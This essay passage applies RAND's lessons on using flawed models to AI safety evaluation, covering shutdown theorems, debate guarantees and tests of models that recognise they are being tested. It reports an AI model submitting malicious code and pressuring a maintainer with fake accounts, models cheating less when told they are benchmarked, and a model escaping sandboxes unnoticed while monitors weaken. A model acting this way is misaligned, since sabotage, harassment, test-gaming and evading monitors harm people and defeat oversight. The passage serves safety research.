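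| Aid to thinking | Suggesting tactics to investigate | How many good ideas it produces for its cost |
| Illustration to sell an idea | An architect's scale model | Whether it represents the idea, and whether the benefits are real |
| Training aid | A simulator for train drivers | Whether trainees learn the intended behaviour |

A RAND program called DRIVE shows how a false model can be useful inside an automatic system. DRIVE scheduled repairs of aircraft parts on the assumption that failures were more predictable than decades of data showed. The Air Force installed a prototype at a depot in Utah, and early results suggested it scheduled repairs as promised. The false assumption did no harm there, because the Air Force could judge the schedules by their results. But Hodges warned against testing such a system with its own model, because that is the easiest test it could face. Developers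 make the same mistake if they evaluate a language model with the reward model they used to train it.

A bad model can aid thinking by suggesting an idea, but the evidence for the idea has to come from somewhere else. Hodges proposed that, as a cheaper alternative to combat models, researchers could hire his 15-year-old nephew to write numbers on blank briefing charts, then keep the charts for which they could think of a plausible explanation. Modellers already did something similar when they adjusted their models until the results looked reasonable. The comparison is a little unfair, because an analyst can trace a model's surprising result back to an assumption and ask whether it is true, which nobody can do with the nephew's numbers.

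Selling an idea is the easiest use to abuse. Hodges's colleagues were planning a spreadsheet to show the Navy that it could spend more on transport and less on spare parts. A crude model could illustrate that point, but the Navy might then use it to decide how much to move from one budget to the other. Clients also tended to trust a number more if it came from a computer. Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, had blamed this kind of problem on both officials and experts. Officials did not know how a model had produced its information, and the experts who did know took no responsibility for how officials used it.

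A training aid can be deliberately unrealistic. Some train simulators showed stripes in the side windows instead of telegraph poles, because simulated poles seemed to flicker at certain speeds and distracted trainees. At the US Army's National Training Center, visiting brigades fought an unusually skilled opponent that knew the terrain, so that their mistakes would have consequences. Such an opponent is good for training, but it makes a brigade's defeat there weak evidence that its tactics or equipment would fail in a war.

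### Rejecting a weapon with an easy test

An a fortiori argument concludes that what is true in one case must also be true in a case where the reasons for it are stronger. One of Hodges's colleagues studied new weapons with JANUS, a combat simulation in which equipment works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. He or she valued it because it "limits the bullshit" of people promoting new technology. If a weapon does badly even in JANUS, it should do worse in combat.

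Suppose the Army will buy a missile only if at least 70 per cent (an invented figure) of shots destroy their targets. To destroy a target, the missile has to find it, keep its guidance signal and explode properly.

| | Finds target | Keeps signal | Explodes properly | Shots that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile A, simulation | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Missile B, simulation | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
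| Missile B, combat slightly harder | 92% | 92% | 92% | 78% |
| Missile B, combat much harder | 85% | 85% | 85% | 61% |

The Army can reject missile A, because combat can only lower its 65 per cent. Missile B passes the simulation, but that does not show it is worth buying, because it might fail in combat and the simulation does not measure how much harder combat is.

The argument for rejecting missile A depends on three claims:

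- The missile falls short in the simulation.
- Combat is at least as hard on the missile as the simulation.
- Harder conditions strengthen the case against buying it.

Only the first is a matter of calculation. The Army needs evidence from outside the simulation for the other two, and the third is easy to get wrong. Suppose the Army only wants something better than its existing missile, which scores 70 per cent in the same simulation. If combat would cut the existing missile to 40 per cent and missile A to 50, the Army should buy missile A. The argument works against a new weapon that is more delicate than the old one, but may fail against one that is more rugged.

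Simple models are better for such arguments. An analyst who uses a simulation with 200 uncertain settings has to show that every setting makes the test easier, or at least that their combined effect does. Hodges also cites RAND research in which tiny changes to the inputs of simple combat models produced very different outcomes, so analysts could not always find the direction of an effect by adjusting the model.

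The same logic can support a proposal if the test is harder on it than reality would be. The ground-refuelled system won Wohlstetter's comparison even though many of the simplifications favoured its rivals, so its real advantage was probably larger than the calculated one.

### Theorems and toy games about agents

Hodges's list also helps with results from agent foundations. An impossibility theorem can be proved without experiments, but it applies to a trained model only if the model meets its conditions. Until someone knows whether the model does, the theorem is an aid to thinking. Thornley used the shutdown theorem this way, as a guide to the kind of preferences a safe agent would need.

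Utility indifference failed even for an imaginary agent with a perfectly written utility function, so it is not sufficient by itself. This result does not establish that a trained model would fail in the same way. Real developers cannot write a perfect utility function, which could make the method do worse in practice, but a trained model may also have habits of deference, learned from human text, that a pure maximiser lacks.

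A toy game can refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Garber and colleagues' game about deleting files is unrealistic, but it disproves the claim that a system with the same goals as a person will always defer to that person. It provides no evidence about how often real systems would fail to defer. Likewise, the off-switch game's threshold of 43 per cent comes from invented payoffs, so it is no guide to real systems.

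A guarantee under idealised assumptions is often like missile B's pass in the simulation. To judge how much it shows, a developer has to check whether each assumption makes the problem easier or harder than it really is.

| Result | Assumption | Compared with reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate theorem | The judge carries out the final check correctly | Easier |
| 2018 debate theorem | The critic can find any flaw | Easier |
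| Doubly-efficient debate | The dishonest system has far more computing power | Usually harder |
| Quantilizer, worst case | The most harmful plan has the highest score | Usually harder |
| Quantilizer | Ordinary behaviour seldom does serious harm | Depends on the task |

Assumptions that make the problem harder need no further checking. A developer can check the others one at a time, as in the safety case for debate. A guarantee that holds only under favorable assumptions is still useful for choosing what to study. If a debate protocol failed even with perfect debaters and a perfect judge, there would be little point in training models to use it.

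### Plans that do tolerably well under many assumptions

RAND's early analysts usually looked for the best plan under one set of assumptions. Paul Davis, who worked at RAND after serving as a senior Pentagon official, describes how this could go wrong in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (2010). Around 1980, many analysts recommended abolishing the Army's light divisions because mechanised divisions did better for the money in simulated wars in central Europe. In the 1980s, planners for the Persian Gulf concentrated so much on a Soviet attack that they were unprepared when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

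Analysts often left out factors they could not measure, such as leadership or determination, and defended this as cautious. Davis points out that leaving a factor out amounts to assuming it has no effect, which is often plainly false. He wants planners to estimate such factors from history or try a range of values. He also wants them to choose forces that can take on unexpected missions, cope with unexpected circumstances and recover from shocks. The forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 adjusted well to surprises during the invasion, but were not flexible enough to deal with the insurgency that followed.

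RAND researchers led by Robert Lempert developed a systematic version of this approach, called robust decision making. The analyst runs a model many times under different assumptions, finds the combinations in which a proposed plan does badly, changes the plan and tries again. The analyst can compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any plan could have achieved in the same circumstances. Here are invented scores for three forces that cost the same.

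| Force | War in central Europe | War in the Persian Gulf | Crisis in the Balkans | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Light | 30 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Mixed | 70 | 55 | 55 | 15 |

The mixed force is never the best, but it always scores within 15 points of the best. If the two smaller conflicts are equally likely, a planner who maximises the expected score should choose the heavy force only when the chance of a European war is above 75 per cent. The mixed force suits a planner who has no firm basis for estimating that chance.

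The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the cases. A force that does tolerably well in these three might be useless in a fourth that nobody thought of. Making a plan robust to every remote possibility will also make it do worse in the likely ones.

Under this approach, a laboratory would favour safeguards that work whichever theory of AI behaviour is right. A shutdown control outside the model works whether the model has stable goals, a character or neither. Training in the style of Thornley's POST agents depends much more on one theory, so it makes sense as an addition to outside controls but would be a poor substitute for them.

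### Testing models that recognise tests

Unlike RAND, alignment researchers can run the system they are theorising about thousands of times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made good use of this after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

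In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the incident. The team replayed it with a simulated internet and edited the summary of earlier work that the model received. This let them rerun the incident with one fact changed, which historians cannot do with the Cuban missile crisis. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although when the team asked it separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

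The team then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
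| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 seem much better, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising tests.

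This problem is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Suspicion does not always affect behaviour, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that it sometimes does. Investigators who examined the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to something the model did in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic has said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

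If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test is easier than real use. A developer can then reason, as the Army did about its missiles, that a model that misbehaves even in the test is not ready for release, but that good behaviour in the test does not show a model is safe.

However, models do not always do better in tests than in real use. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its target is simulated, and in 89 per cent of AISI's runs GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the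 rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

A small, tentative experiment fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when it was told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Developers therefore need to find out what a model thinks a test is for before deciding which way the result is biased. AISI recommends taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 described the real people it attacked in July as simulated too.

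One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) describes a test whose transcripts none of the models studied could reliably distinguish from real use, though later models might be able to. Another remedy is to monitor models during training and use, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines with fixed tests.

Monitoring is becoming less reliable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concluded that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the best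 earlier model. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Because it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor could see only the model's actions, and the model's usual safeguards were off.

Gao and colleagues could test their over-optimisation formula directly, because the model had little reason to behave differently when observed. Theories about what a model would do when the stakes are high are harder to test, because a safe experiment has to remove the stakes and the model may notice their absence.

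### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often with a computer checking every step. This makes the mathematics, one of Strauch's three parts of an analysis, much less work. Choosing the assumptions and interpreting the result, the other two parts, are as hard as before.

A computer check would have exposed the error in the first proof about prover-estimator debate, but it could not have shown whether real arguments meet the corrected definition of stability. Carroll's theorem about linear contracts would pass any such check, but an engineer who overlooked its assumption about severe harm could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

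When proofs take little effort, it becomes practical to vary the assumptions. A researcher could ask an AI system which of the six conditions in Thornley's theorem are necessary and, for each of those, request a counterexample showing that the theorem fails without it. Someone working on debate could ask how the guarantee changes as the judge makes more mistakes. Few people would have tried twenty variations when each took a mathematician weeks. The results would show which assumptions matter most, much as robust decision making does for a defence plan.

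Somebody then has to test whether trained models satisfy those assumptions. AI systems can help design and run the experiments, but people will need to check the AI systems' choices carefully, because a valid proof of safety can rest on a convenient but false assumption. The few researchers in and near agent foundations would now do better to spend less time on proofs and more on testing whether models meet the conditions of existing theorems.
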